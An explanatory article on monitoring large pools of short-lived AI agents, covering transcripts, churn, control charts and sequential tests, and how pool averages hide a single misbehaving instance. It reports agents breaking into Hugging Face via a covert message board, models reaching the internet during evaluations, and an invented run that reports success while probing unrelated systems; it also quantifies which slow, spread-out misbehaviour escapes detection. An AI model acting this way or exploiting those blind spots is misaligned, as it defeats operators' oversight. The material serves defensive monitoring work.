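# Monitoring large pools of short-lived AI instances: what pool-level metrics show and what they hide

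## What a pool of short-lived AI instances is and what operators record

A pool of AI instances is the set of running copies of an AI model or agent that one operator monitors as a group. Each instance has its own context (the text it has received and produced so far) and ends when its task finishes, its budget runs out or its server process stops. Large AI companies now run tens of thousands of instances at once, many of them for minutes or hours. Staff can't follow each one, so operators rely heavily on numbers computed over the whole pool, such as averages, error rates and percentiles. How much operators can learn from these numbers about a single misbehaving instance depends on what they recorded and how much of that detail was lost in the calculation.

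### Agent runs and serving replicas

Engineers use the word "instance" for two things. One is an agent run, which is everything one AI agent does from start to end. The agent is a language model in a loop with tools. The model produces text, some of which is a command such as "run this test". Ordinary software executes the command and adds the result to the model's context for the next step. The run begins when a person, a timer or another agent submits a task. It ends when the agent reports the task finished, uses up its allotted time or money, or crashes, or when someone cancels it.

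A serving replica is one server process that holds a copy of the model and answers requests. It begins when the process loads the model's weights, the numbers set during training, into memory. It ends when the operator needs fewer servers or installs a new version, or when the hardware fails. A replica may serve many users in that time.

An agent run that makes 200 calls to the model may reach dozens of replicas, each of which may be serving other runs at the same time. Corrupted memory in one replica can therefore put a few wrong words into hundreds of runs, none of which looks broken by itself. An agent that starts deleting files outside its task still sends ordinary requests to the replicas, so their speed and error counts stay normal. Engineers can also compare a replica that stays up for weeks with its own past behaviour, but most agent runs end long before they build up enough history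 for that.

### One agent run from launch to shutdown

When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, the operator's software sets up the run before the model generates any output. It gives the run an identifier, writes its instructions, selects its tools, starts an isolated workspace and adds one to a count of runs started. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how engineers keep agents working, treats this preparation as a separate phase because several current frameworks assemble a new workflow for each request and keep changing it during the task. Two runs of nominally the same agent may therefore start from different configurations, and an investigator has to guess what they were if the operator didn't record them.

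Once the loop is running, the software can write logs, which list timestamped events such as a test command ending in an error. It can also build a trace, which links the timed steps of one job so that an engineer can see where the time went. Counters keep running totals of tool calls, errors and text processed. The fullest record is the transcript, the stored sequence of inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and outputs.

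Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, an earlier version of the same survey, write a run as

σ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ),

where each s is a state of the system and each a is an action. They start from an existing definition of a faulty step. Let f(σ) be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Step i is faulty if f(σ) = 0 and replacing aᵢ with a normal step would have made the run succeed. They find this too narrow, since the trouble may lie in the prompt before the first step, or in a finished answer that is wrong. But even the narrow definition needs the whole sequence. An error count of 3 does not contain the i.

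Transcripts also have gaps. On a long task, an agent fills its context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, and then continues from a summary of its earlier work. An operator who saved only the last window would have that summary but no full record of the earlier work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes automated investigators at OpenAI that read the available transcripts across an agent's several windows. Agents can also launch subagents, each with its own context, and unless the records link each subagent to the agent that launched it, one job looks like several unrelated ones.

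Some evidence lies outside the run, in the files, code changes, network look-ups and messages that agents leave in shared services. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, they coordinated through an improvised message board in Artifactory, a package manager from which programs fetch software components. Such traces can outlast the agent that made them, but they may carry only the name of a shared account, and then someone still has to work out which run was responsible.

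The run then stops, though not always at the right point. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues describes agents that quit before finishing, and others that delegate to subagents in a chain that continues until it hits a depth limit or a timeout. A software build can also terminate normally but leave a program full of bugs, and the "runs completed" counter still goes up. At shutdown the operator's software typically deletes the workspace, including anything that hasn't been copied elsewhere.

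### From ten records to one number

A per-instance record is data stored under one instance's identity, such as its transcript or its error count. A pool-level metric is one number computed over many instances. The table takes ten invented agent runs and summarizes three of their measurements in the usual ways. Run 9 is the only bad run. It finished its task, reported success and spent the rest of its time probing unrelated systems.

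| Measurement | Runs 1 to 10, in order | Pool-level metric | What the metric discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 20, 22, 19, 21, 20, 18, 23, 20, 58, 19 | Mean: 24 | The spread; ten runs of 24 calls give the same mean |
| Reported failure | no, no, yes, no, no, no, yes, no, no, no | Failure rate: 20% | Which runs failed, how badly, and anything wrong in a "success" |
| Minutes | 12, 14, 11, 13, 12, 10, 15, 12, 41, 11 | 90th percentile: 15 | How far the longest run went beyond 15 |

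Run 9 raises the mean to 24 calls, since the other nine runs average about 20, but a slightly harder batch of tasks could produce the same mean. The failure rate counts run 9 as healthy. The 90th percentile is the smallest value that at least 90% of the runs do not exceed, so it would stay at 15 minutes even if run 9 had lasted 400. An operator can compute all three metrics from the per-instance records, along with others that nobody thought of at the time, but cannot reconstruct the records from the metrics.

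An operator can check every instance but publish a pool-level metric, which makes some official figures easy to misread. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, passes every action of its internal agents through a monitor before execution. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, which is at least 21,000 actions. The rate would be the same whether those actions came from 21,000 different runs or from a few hundred persistent ones.

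### How large the pools are

Those figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post that proposes, among other measures, public reporting on how well a company oversees its agents. Mint and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* both put the pool at about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. If the billion decisions came from those agents, each made one roughly every 80 seconds, day and night.

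OpenAI's nearest equivalent figure is a total over time. The trade outlet IT Brief Australia reported that, by March 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system had covered tens of millions of internal coding-agent transcripts in five months. Even 20 million would average about 130,000 a day.

The two companies' numbers measure different things, and what connects them is churn, the rate at which instances end and new ones take their place. In a steady pool, Little's law from queueing theory gives

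churn = number running at once ÷ mean lifetime.

A pool of 30,000 instances that run for an average of 45 minutes replaces 40,000 instances an hour, or 960,000 a day. If the average run is six hours, the pool replaces 120,000 a day. Operators therefore need to know both how many instances are running and how long they last on average to estimate how many separate histories they would have to examine.

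Little public data exists on instance lifetimes. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* gives Anthropic findings from early 2026 on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In the longest-running sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. These figures cover only the extreme end of the distribution, and they measure working time, not how long a session stayed open. Inc. Russia reports that in a later Anthropic study of the company's own staff, 80% of the time in Claude sessions went to waiting for a person to answer. A session can stay open for hours and contain only minutes of activity, so an operator that records errors per hour has to decide whether to count open time or working time.

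### Why operators aggregate

The first reason is that resources are limited, and people's attention is scarcer than disk space. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had enough on file to scan about that many transcripts after the fact. But the staff study in Inc. Russia estimates that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their own agents produce. Automated review lets operators check more transcripts, but people still read few of them. According to Mint, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers of automated checks before the human response, and Diario TI describes the arrangement as using little computing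 power at the start and more on the cases that get through.

Aggregate metrics are also available sooner than transcript reviews. A counter is up to date within seconds, and an operator can plot it as it changes, for instance on a control chart, which has limits that the metric should rarely cross while the process is unchanged. Reading a transcript carefully takes longer and may finish after the run has ended. This advantage is shrinking, however. OpenAI's March system reviewed actions after they happened, but the company aimed to reduce the delay so that checks might eventually come before the action. Anthropic's monitor already checks actions before they happen, usually within seconds.

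Even if computing gets cheaper, privacy will remain a reason to record counts rather than full transcripts. A customer's transcripts may hold trade secrets or personal data, while a count of flagged requests exposes far less. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) describes a service that Anthropic opened to business customers in November 2026. Automated monitoring looks for misuse across many requests, the transcripts stay in storage that the customer controls, and the customer's own security team reads the flagged ones. Anthropic receives monitoring metadata but cannot open the prompts and responses. The customer therefore holds the full record of each instance, while Anthropic has the view across all customers.

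### One instance, a small group, or all of them

An alarm about an AI agent can mean that one instance misbehaved, that a small group did, or that the whole pool shifted. One agent may misbehave because of an odd document in its context, and stopping that run may be enough. The members of a small group usually share something the rest of the pool lacks, such as a task, a test environment, a message channel or a human attacker. Abdullahi mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which the attackers divided the work among several agents, which can make each request look harmless when a filter checks it alone. A shift of the whole pool points to something every instance received, such as a new model version or a changed instruction, and the remedy is to withdraw it.

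It is often unclear at first whether an incident was an isolated failure or part of a wider problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes outside investigators trying to find out. For such cases, METR, a non-profit that studies AI systems, proposes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and examining the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Training is worth examining because it affects every copy of a model.

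Copies of one model share their weights, so two instances differ only in their context and in the random choice of words. If a situation leads one copy to break a rule with probability 0.3, every other copy in that situation has the same probability of breaking it. A machine fault in one replica, by contrast, affects only that machine.

The effect on a pool can be large even when the average rate of misbehaviour is tiny. Take 30,000 runs a day, of which one in 10,000 misbehaves over the long term. If the runs are independent, the operator sees about three cases a day, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Now suppose instead that the behaviour appears only in one faulty test environment, which turns up on one day in a hundred, catches 300 runs and trips all of them. The long-term average is still three a day, but it consists of 99 days with no cases and one day with 300, and the standard deviation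 is about 30. The general formula for N runs that each misbehave with probability p is

variance = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between any two runs. In this example ρ is only about 0.01, and it multiplies the variance by nearly 300.

The size of ρ in a real pool has to be measured, because the argument from shared weights does not settle it. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet, all built by the same outside partner. This clustering is consistent with the argument, but the cases also shared an environment, and agents with quite different weights might have escaped a badly sealed environment too. Either way, for someone investigating a single bad run, the instance may be long gone, but a fresh copy in the same situation may well do the same thing again.

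## Control charts for a pool-level metric

The number of flagged runs per hour will vary even when nothing about the agents has changed. If it rises from 50 one hour to 58 the next, the operator has to decide whether to investigate the increase. Manufacturers developed statistical process control, whose main tool is the control chart, for this kind of decision.

### Ordinary variation and variation with a cause

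Walter Shewhart, whose 1931 book on manufacturing quality set out the approach, attributed variation to two kinds of cause. Common causes are part of the process, and nobody can remove them without changing it. Assignable causes are unusual disruptions that someone can find and fix. Lawson's *An Introduction to Acceptance Sampling and SPC with R* (2021) covers the standard charts. Its chapter *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* illustrates the distinction with a boy who recorded his school bus's arrival times for about five weeks. Two arrivals fell above the upper limit, one on a day when the door opener had broken and the other on a day when the bus had a new driver. Traffic, weather and boarding times accounted for the rest of the variation.

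An operator who rolls back a model after an ordinary bad hour adds a new disturbance to the process. Lawson's chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes that the quality-control writer W. Edwards Deming called such reactions "tampering", and warns that they increase variation. Dismissing a real change as noise is also harmful, especially with short-lived agents, because the runs that caused the change may have ended and their workspaces may be gone by the time anyone looks.

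Engineers use control charts in two phases. In Phase I, they establish a baseline from past data. They plot at least 25 points and investigate each point outside the provisional limits. If they find a cause that they can prevent in future, they remove the point and recalculate the limits. This may take several rounds. In Phase II, they keep the limits fixed and plot new data as it arrives.

In one of Lawson's examples, a plant made cardboard cans for orange juice. Inspectors took 30 samples of 50 cans each, and two samples had too many defects. An inexperienced temporary operator was at the machine during one, and a new batch of cardboard went into production during the other. The plant took precautions against both problems and removed the two samples from the baseline. In an AI pool, the equivalent might be an hour in which a broken tool caused hundreds of harmless flags.

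### The p-chart with 10,000 runs an hour

The usual Shewhart chart for a proportion is the p-chart. If the baseline proportion is p̄ and each plotted point covers n items, the limits are

p̄ ± 3 √[ p̄(1 − p̄) / n ].

The square root is the standard deviation of a proportion when each item independently has the same chance of being defective. Setting the control limits at three standard deviations is a convention that keeps false alarms rare.

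If a pool completes 10,000 agent runs an hour and a monitor flags 0.5% of them, the expected count is 50 flagged runs an hour, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 7. Control limits three standard deviations from the expected count are about 29 and 71. Reaching the upper limit takes about 21 extra flagged runs in one hour.

Even an unchanged process will cross the limits sometimes. The average run length is the mean number of plotted points before a chart signals (a "run" here is a series of points, not an agent run). For a normally distributed metric, the chance that a point falls more than three standard deviations from the mean is 0.0027, so the average run length is 1/0.0027, or about 370 points. An hourly chart would therefore give a false alarm about once every 15 days. Counts near 50 are slightly skewed, and the exact binomial calculation for them gives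 an average run length of about 400 hours. Roughly four out of five of those false alarms are above the upper limit.

The chart detects a change more reliably when it affects more runs. One bad run adds at most one to a count that ordinarily varies by seven. If ten extra runs misbehave in the same hour and the monitor flags them all, the count will exceed the limit only about one time in 20. If a new model version raises every run's chance of a flag from 0.5% to 0.8%, the expected count becomes 80, and the chart has a better than 80% chance of signalling within the first hour. In all three cases, a misbehaving run adds to the count only if the monitor recognizes the behaviour and flags it.

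### Small rises that last for hours

A p-chart with a single three-sigma rule uses only the latest point. If the count rises to about 57 and stays there, each hour looks normal by itself, although a whole day of such hours would be very unlikely without a change. Two other charts also use data from earlier hours.

The EWMA chart plots an exponentially weighted moving average. With xᵢ as the count in hour i, it is

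zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁,

starting from the baseline mean μ. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly old hours lose weight. The limits are

μ ± Lσ √[ λ/(2 − λ) × (1 − (1 − λ)²ⁱ) ],

where σ is the standard deviation of the count and L sets the width. Lawson uses λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938. In the example, the upper limit then settles at about 57. It is much closer to 50 than the p-chart's limit because an average over many hours varies less than a single count.

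The CUSUM chart adds up deviations from the baseline. It goes back to E. S. Page's "Continuous inspection schemes" (1954), a paper that *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) also cites. First convert each count to standard deviations from the mean, yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/σ. The sum that watches for increases is

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k),

and the chart signals when C exceeds h. A second sum watches for decreases in the same way. Engineers usually set k to half the shift they want to find quickly, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation, and Lawson pairs it with h = 5. In flagged runs, the rule is simple: each hour, add the count minus 53.5, never let the total fall below zero, and raise an alarm above about 35.

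The following invented counts show all three charts at work, with both running values starting at their baseline.

| Hour | Flagged runs (p-chart limit: 71) | EWMA (limit: about 57) | CUSUM, in flagged runs (limit: about 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 49.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 55 | 50.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 61 | 52.7 | 9 |
| 4 | 58 | 53.8 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 63 | 55.6 | 23 |
| 6 | 57 | 55.9 | 26.5 |
| 7 | 66 | 57.9 | 39 |

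The EWMA and CUSUM charts both signal in the seventh hour, but the p-chart never does. The table below shows how general this advantage is, using Lawson's average run lengths for lasting increases of different sizes, converted to the example.

| Lasting increase | Extra flagged runs an hour | Shewhart chart, mean hours to alarm | CUSUM, mean hours | EWMA (λ = 0.2), mean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
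| None (false alarms) | 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 σ | 3.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 σ | 7 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 σ | 14 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 σ | 21 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM chart detects a one-sigma shift in 10.4 hours on average, compared with 43.9 for the Shewhart chart, even though it gives fewer false alarms. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, the manual for a statistics program, quotes the same fourfold advantage from a 1976 paper by Lucas and recommends CUSUM charts for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. About 73 extra flagged runs would occur before the CUSUM alarm and about 310 before the Shewhart alarm.

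The order reverses for a short burst. If all the extra runs come in one hour and the count then returns to normal, a p-chart needs about 22 of them to signal. The EWMA needs about 35 if it was at 50 beforehand, because it gives the latest hour a weight of only one-fifth. A CUSUM starting from zero needs 39. Engineers therefore often run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM chart together, or raise λ to 0.4, which detects large shifts sooner but small ones somewhat later. None of these settings helps much when the extra runs arrive slowly. Thirty bad runs spread over ten hours add three an hour, less than the 3.5 that the CUSUM subtracts, and will usually go undetected.

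Published uses of control charts on deployed AI come mainly from medicine, where the models change less often than agents do. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, describes a proposal by Feng and colleagues to track a model's inputs, the outcomes it should predict and the relationship between them, with statistical limits around the normal range. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* reports on charts for software that outlines organs and bones before radiotherapy. Across a whole department, rules for detecting lasting shifts and steady drifts found one shift, in the outlines of the humerus, and nothing else that the researchers could link to a change in the data or to staff trusting the software too readily. They suggested charting each user separately, which might make overreliance or a learning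 curve easier to see. An average across a department, or across a pool of agents, can stay level while one member's results change.

### When the task mix changes and runs are correlated

The limits so far are valid only if every run has the same, independent 0.5% chance of being flagged, which is rarely true of real pools. Suppose 90% of runs are routine coding, flagged 0.3% of the time, and 10% are security work, flagged 2.3% of the time, for an overall rate of 0.5%. If the share of security work rises to 25% in the evening, the expected count rises to 80 and the p-chart will probably signal, although the agents behave as before on both kinds of task. If security work stops for an hour, the expected count falls to 30, and 20 extra flags from misbehaving runs would bring it back to the usual 50.

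The direct remedy is to adjust for the mix by multiplying the number of runs of each kind by that kind's baseline rate, adding the results to get an expected count, and charting the difference between the observed and expected counts. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a medical version that tracks how often AI products report each finding on chest X-rays. Its CUSUM charts adjust for patients' age and sex and are designed to detect both increases and decreases in the rate of positive findings. One stated limitation is that these two variables may miss part of the variation between patients. Agents' tasks differ in more ways than two variables can capture, so adjusting for task type alone would probably leave a good deal of variation unexplained too.

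Correlation between runs causes a similar problem. By the variance formula given earlier, a correlation ρ of 0.0002 between any two runs triples the variance of the count when there are 10,000 runs in an hour. A slow tool, a popular prompt or a shared test environment could cause such a correlation by making all the runs in some hours slightly more likely to trigger the monitor.

That value of ρ is equivalent to letting the true flag rate vary from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points around its mean of 0.5%. On 10,000 runs, this adds a standard deviation of 10 flagged runs to the original 7. Variances add, so

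total standard deviation = √(7.05² + 10²) ≈ 12.2,

and the upper three-sigma limit moves from 71 to about 87. An operator now needs about 37 extra flagged runs in one hour instead of 21. If the operator keeps the textbook limits, the chart will give a false alarm about every 13 hours instead of every 15 days.

A larger pool doesn't solve this. With a million runs an hour, chance variation between independent runs shrinks to 0.007 percentage points, but the hourly swing is still 0.1 points. The limit therefore stays about 0.3 points above the mean, which is now about 3,000 extra flagged runs an hour.

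### Laney's adjusted p-chart

Overdispersion is variation beyond what the binomial formula predicts. *Statistical process control charts for attribute data involving very large sample sizes* (Mohammed, Panesar and colleagues, 2013) explains, for healthcare data, that overdispersion can put most of the points on a chart outside the limits when samples are very large. The textbook limits account only for variation within each sample, not between samples.

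*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, a chapter of an online textbook, reprints data on English emergency departments. The data cover 20 weeks with roughly 280,000 attendances each, and staff saw about 95.3% of patients within four hours. The p-chart limits lie only about 0.12 percentage points on either side of that average. Applying the p-chart formula to the weekly figures puts 16 of the 20 weeks outside the limits, which is too many for a manager to investigate usefully.

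David Laney, a statistician and quality engineer, proposed a remedy in 2002 that Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, summarizes for practitioners. His p′-chart ("p prime") measures the variation between points and widens the limits accordingly:

1. Convert each proportion to zᵢ = (pᵢ − p̄)/σₚᵢ, where σₚᵢ is the binomial standard deviation for that hour or week.
2. Take the absolute difference between each z and the one before it.
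3. Average these differences and divide by 1.128 to get σ_z. The divisor converts the average gap between two independent normal values into a standard deviation.
4. Set the limits at p̄ ± 3σₚᵢσ_z.

If the binomial assumption holds, σ_z is close to 1 and the chart reduces to an ordinary p-chart. For the emergency departments, σ_z is nearly 11, so all 20 weeks fall inside the limits. In the example with 10,000 agent runs, it is about 1.7, which reproduces the limit of 87.

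A simpler alternative is an individuals chart, which estimates the limits from the differences between successive points and ignores sample size. But a pool may complete 4,000 runs in a quiet hour and 20,000 in a busy one, and the quiet hour should have wider limits. Laney (2006), in *Improved Control Charts for Attributes*, makes this point with samples that average 12,429 items, including one of 15,122. His limits vary with sample size. *The I′-chart* describes an improved individuals chart whose limits also vary with sample size and match Laney's. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* applies Laney's method well outside factories, to the share of tests that came back positive.

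Laney recommends the adjusted chart as a safe default, but the adjustment treats all the extra variation as normal. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* shows this in a comparison of 41 hospitals. Several were outliers before a correction for overdispersion, and afterwards only one was worse than expected at the 5% level. The correction may have removed false alarms, hidden hospitals with real problems, or both. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* therefore argues that analysts should first add the variables missing from their model and use a statistical correction only as a last resort. That advice suits agent pools because operators already know each run's task type, model version and tools. If they widen the limits before using that information, they may hide the differences that would have revealed a small misbehaving group.

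Laney's method also assumes that successive points are roughly independent. If flag rates rise and fall smoothly over a day, the differences between neighbouring hours are small and σ_z comes out too low. When successive values have correlation φ, the method estimates the standard deviation as √(1 − φ) times its true value, so at φ = 0.75 the limits are half as wide as they should be. Adjusting for the time of day before drawing the chart removes the predictable part of this variation.

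### Model updates and contaminated baselines

A new model version can change the normal flag rate even when nothing has gone wrong, and the old limits then no longer apply. The orange juice plant also needed new limits after engineers adjusted the machine and the defect rate fell from 21.5% to about 11%. The engineers calculated them from 24 new samples. Collecting 25 points on an hourly chart takes just over a day after an update, so if the operator changes the model, the instructions or the tools every day, the chart may never leave Phase I.

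Short baselines also produce inaccurate limits. Lawson simulated baselines of 25 small samples, the usual recommendation, which he takes from the engineering statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. The estimated standard deviation was too low half the time, and more than 10% too low one time in ten. Limits based on those low estimates are too narrow and cause extra false alarms. Gandy and Kvaløy's remedy, which Lawson also describes, repeatedly resamples the baseline data to find limits wide enough that the average run length reaches its target with 90% probability. In Lawson's example with 100 baseline observations, the multiplier L on an EWMA chart rises from 2.938 to 3.384. Gandy and Kvaløy found that widening the limits this way only slightly delays the detection of real shifts.

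Resetting the limits automatically after every update is also risky because it can hide a real problem. If a new version misbehaves more often and raises the flag rate from 0.5% to 0.8%, the reset moves the baseline to 80 flagged runs an hour and the upper limit to about 107, so the higher rate counts as normal. Operators should therefore compare the new version with the old baseline before they adopt a new one. For that comparison, they can start the CUSUM at half its alarm value instead of zero (a "head start"). This cuts the average time to detect a one-sigma shift from 10.4 points to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 points to 430.

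The baseline may also contain misbehaviour from the beginning. If 20 of the usual 50 flagged runs each hour come from agents probing systems outside their tasks, they will not trigger an alarm, because a control chart detects changes. A process can be stable at an unacceptable level. The orange juice plant's process, for example, counted as stable while more than a fifth of its cans were defective. Reading a sample of the 50 flagged transcripts is the only way to find out what the baseline consists of.

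Occasional misbehaviour in the baseline causes a different problem: it widens the limits. In Lawson's example of a factory making electrical coils, one unusually variable sample, from a day when the factory tried a new supplier, increased the average range and made other faults harder to detect. The effect on Laney's chart can be much larger. If 24 of 25 baseline hours have about 50 flagged runs each and one has 300, the mean rises to 60, and the two large jumps into and out of the bad hour push the upper limit from 71 to about 135. An analyst who looks at the chart will notice the hour with 300, but software that recalculates limits without review may keep it in the baseline for weeks. Some programs screen out extreme jumps by default, including qicharts2, the package behind *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*.

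An operator can clean a baseline only while the underlying records exist. At one site in the FAMOS study, the researchers extracted their data after the system's 30-day retention period had ended, so they could not repeat the analysis of the AI outputs there. An operator who discovers in October that August's baseline included a misbehaving group will have the same problem if only the hourly counts remain.

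### Several metrics at once

Operators usually watch more than a flag rate. They may also chart errors, tool calls, run time and cost, and each extra chart adds false alarms. Lawson's chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* gives the probability that at least one of m independent three-sigma charts signals at a given point as 1 − (1 − 0.0027)ᵐ. For 20 charts plotted hourly, this is about 5%, or a false alarm roughly every 19 hours.

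Separate charts can also miss unusual combinations. Suppose mean tool calls and mean run time normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. In one hour, tool calls are two standard deviations above average and run time is two below. Neither metric crosses its three-sigma limit, but so many calls in so little time is very unusual for this pool and might come from agents scanning a network.

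Hotelling's T-squared combines the metrics into one number:

T² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of current values, μ the list of baseline means, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each metric varies and how each pair moves together. For two metrics measured in standard deviations from their means, it becomes

T² = (y₁² − 2ry₁y₂ + y₂²) / (1 − r²),

with r as their correlation. The odd hour gives T² = 40. An hour in which both metrics are two standard deviations above average gives only 4.4, since they usually rise together. With a known baseline and the usual false alarm rate of 0.0027, the limit is 11.8. In a manufacturing example with 20 samples and two measurements, Lawson finds two samples outside the T-squared limit that separate charts of the same data don't show.

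The method needs a longer baseline because the analyst must estimate every variance and correlation, which makes 210 estimates for twenty metrics. Even with two metrics and a baseline of 25 hourly points, allowing for estimation error raises the limit from 11.8 to 16.8. Frequent model updates therefore do more harm here than on a p-chart. A large T² also doesn't identify which metrics moved or which runs moved them, so the operator has to check the separate metrics and the per-instance records.

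### Tests that remain valid under continuous checking

After a model update, an engineer may compare the new flag rate with the old one every hour and stop as soon as the difference is statistically significant. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if the engineer chooses the sample size beforehand and tests once. If the engineer tests the accumulating data at ten equally spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it grows with further tests.

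Sequential tests allow for continuous checking. One version keeps a score that starts at 1 and changes after every agent run. Let p₀ be the baseline flag rate and p₁ a higher rate that would worry the operator. If the monitor flags the run, multiply the score by p₁/p₀. Otherwise multiply it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀). If the true rate is still p₀, the average multiplier is

p₀ × p₁/p₀ + (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = 1.

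The score then has no tendency to grow on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With the alarm set at 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however often the engineer looks.

With p₀ = 0.5% and p₁ = 1%, each flag doubles the score and each unflagged run reduces it by about 0.5%. If the new model's flag rate is 1%, the score will typically reach 100 after about 2,400 runs, or about 14 minutes at 10,000 runs an hour, so the engineer doesn't have to wait for the hour to end. Detecting a one-sigma increase, from 0.5% to 0.57%, takes just under ten hours with a test designed for it, about as long as with a CUSUM.

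The guarantee makes the test slower to detect a change that comes late. The score tends to shrink while the flag rate remains normal, and after a quiet week the test for the one-sigma increase would need about another week of elevated flags to recover and reach 100. A CUSUM designed for p₀ and p₁ avoids this delay by adding up the logarithms of the same multipliers and resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. The resets prevent a quiet period from delaying detection, but they also remove the lifetime limit on false alarms. A sequential test without resets therefore suits a model rollout, which has a known starting time, and a CUSUM suits indefinite monitoring.

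A test that is checked more often still needs an accurate baseline. The 1% guarantee holds only if each run's chance of a flag, given everything that happened before it, is at most p₀. If the hourly rate has a mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, many normal hours will be above 0.5%, and a test with p₀ set at 0.5% will eventually raise a false alarm. Setting p₀ at 0.7%, two standard deviations above the mean, makes the guarantee more likely to hold, but the test then can't detect a lasting rise from 0.5% to 0.65%.

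## When a pool-level figure hides one misbehaving instance

A control chart for a mean or a flag rate tracks one number for the whole pool. One instance contributes so little to that number that it can behave very strangely without pushing the number past any limit. An operator may still be able to see the instance in another pool-level figure, depending on how the software combines the individual values.

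### Dilution in the pool mean

Suppose n instances each produce a value of some metric, such as tool calls per run, and the values vary independently around their mean with standard deviation σ. One instance misbehaves and its value rises by d standard deviations, or dσ. The mean of the pool then rises by dσ/n. The mean also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of σ/√n, called its standard error. Measured in standard errors, the shift is

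(dσ/n) ÷ (σ/√n) = d/√n.

In a pool of 10,000, an instance ten standard deviations above normal moves the mean by 0.1 standard errors (10 divided by the square root of 10,000). On a chart with three-sigma limits, this raises the chance of crossing the upper limit from 0.14% to 0.19%. The instance would need to be 300 standard deviations above normal to have an even chance of triggering the alarm, or 3,000 in a pool of a million. A flag rate counts each run as either 0 or 1, so with a baseline rate of 0.5%, a flagged run is only about 14 standard deviations above the mean.

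If k instances in a pool of n each shift by d standard deviations, the pool mean moves by kd/√n standard errors. In a pool of 10,000, 30 instances that each shift by ten standard deviations move the mean to the three-sigma limit. If every instance shifts, the mean moves by d√n standard errors, so a rise of only 0.03 standard deviations in each instance reaches the same limit. Quadrupling the size of the pool halves the effect of one bad instance, measured in standard errors, and doubles the effect of a change in all of them. A large pool's mean is therefore very good for detecting a slightly worse model version but close to useless for finding one bad run.

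### The largest single value

An operator can also chart the largest value in the pool. This example assumes for now that the values follow a normal distribution. To keep the pool's false-alarm chance near 1%, each of the 10,000 instances can have only a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold by accident. That puts the threshold about 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. An instance shifted by ten standard deviations exceeds the threshold by more than five on average, so the test almost never misses that instance.

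If the operator repeats the test every hour, a 1% chance of a false alarm per test means about one false alarm every 100 hours. Raising the threshold to 5.0 lengthens that interval to about 370 hours, the same as for the standard control chart. If the chance is kept at 1%, the threshold rises slowly as the pool grows, to about 5.6 for a million instances.

The monitoring software needs each instance's own value when it computes the maximum, but it doesn't have to store every value. It can keep a counter for each live instance, compare each counter with the largest value so far, and delete the counter when the run ends. It should also save the identifier of the instance with the largest value so that the operator can tell which instance reached it.

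The threshold depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution because it lies so far out in the tail. Run times and tool-call counts often have long tails. If the values follow an exponential distribution, the one-in-a-million threshold is 12.8 standard deviations above the mean, so an instance at ten standard deviations doesn't cross it. An operator can set the threshold from past data, but estimating a value that only one ordinary run in a million exceeds takes several million past runs, or several weeks of data at 10,000 runs an hour.

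### A few bad instances among thousands

The mean and the maximum can both stay within their limits when a modest number of instances shift by a modest amount. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 instances each shift by two standard deviations. The mean moves by two standard errors, which is short of its limit, and the largest value crosses 4.75 only about a quarter of the time. The operator can detect this shift more reliably by counting the instances more than three standard deviations above normal. That count averages about 13.5 in an ordinary hour, with a standard deviation of 3.7, and the shift raises the average to about 29. The count then crosses its own three-sigma limit roughly four times in five.

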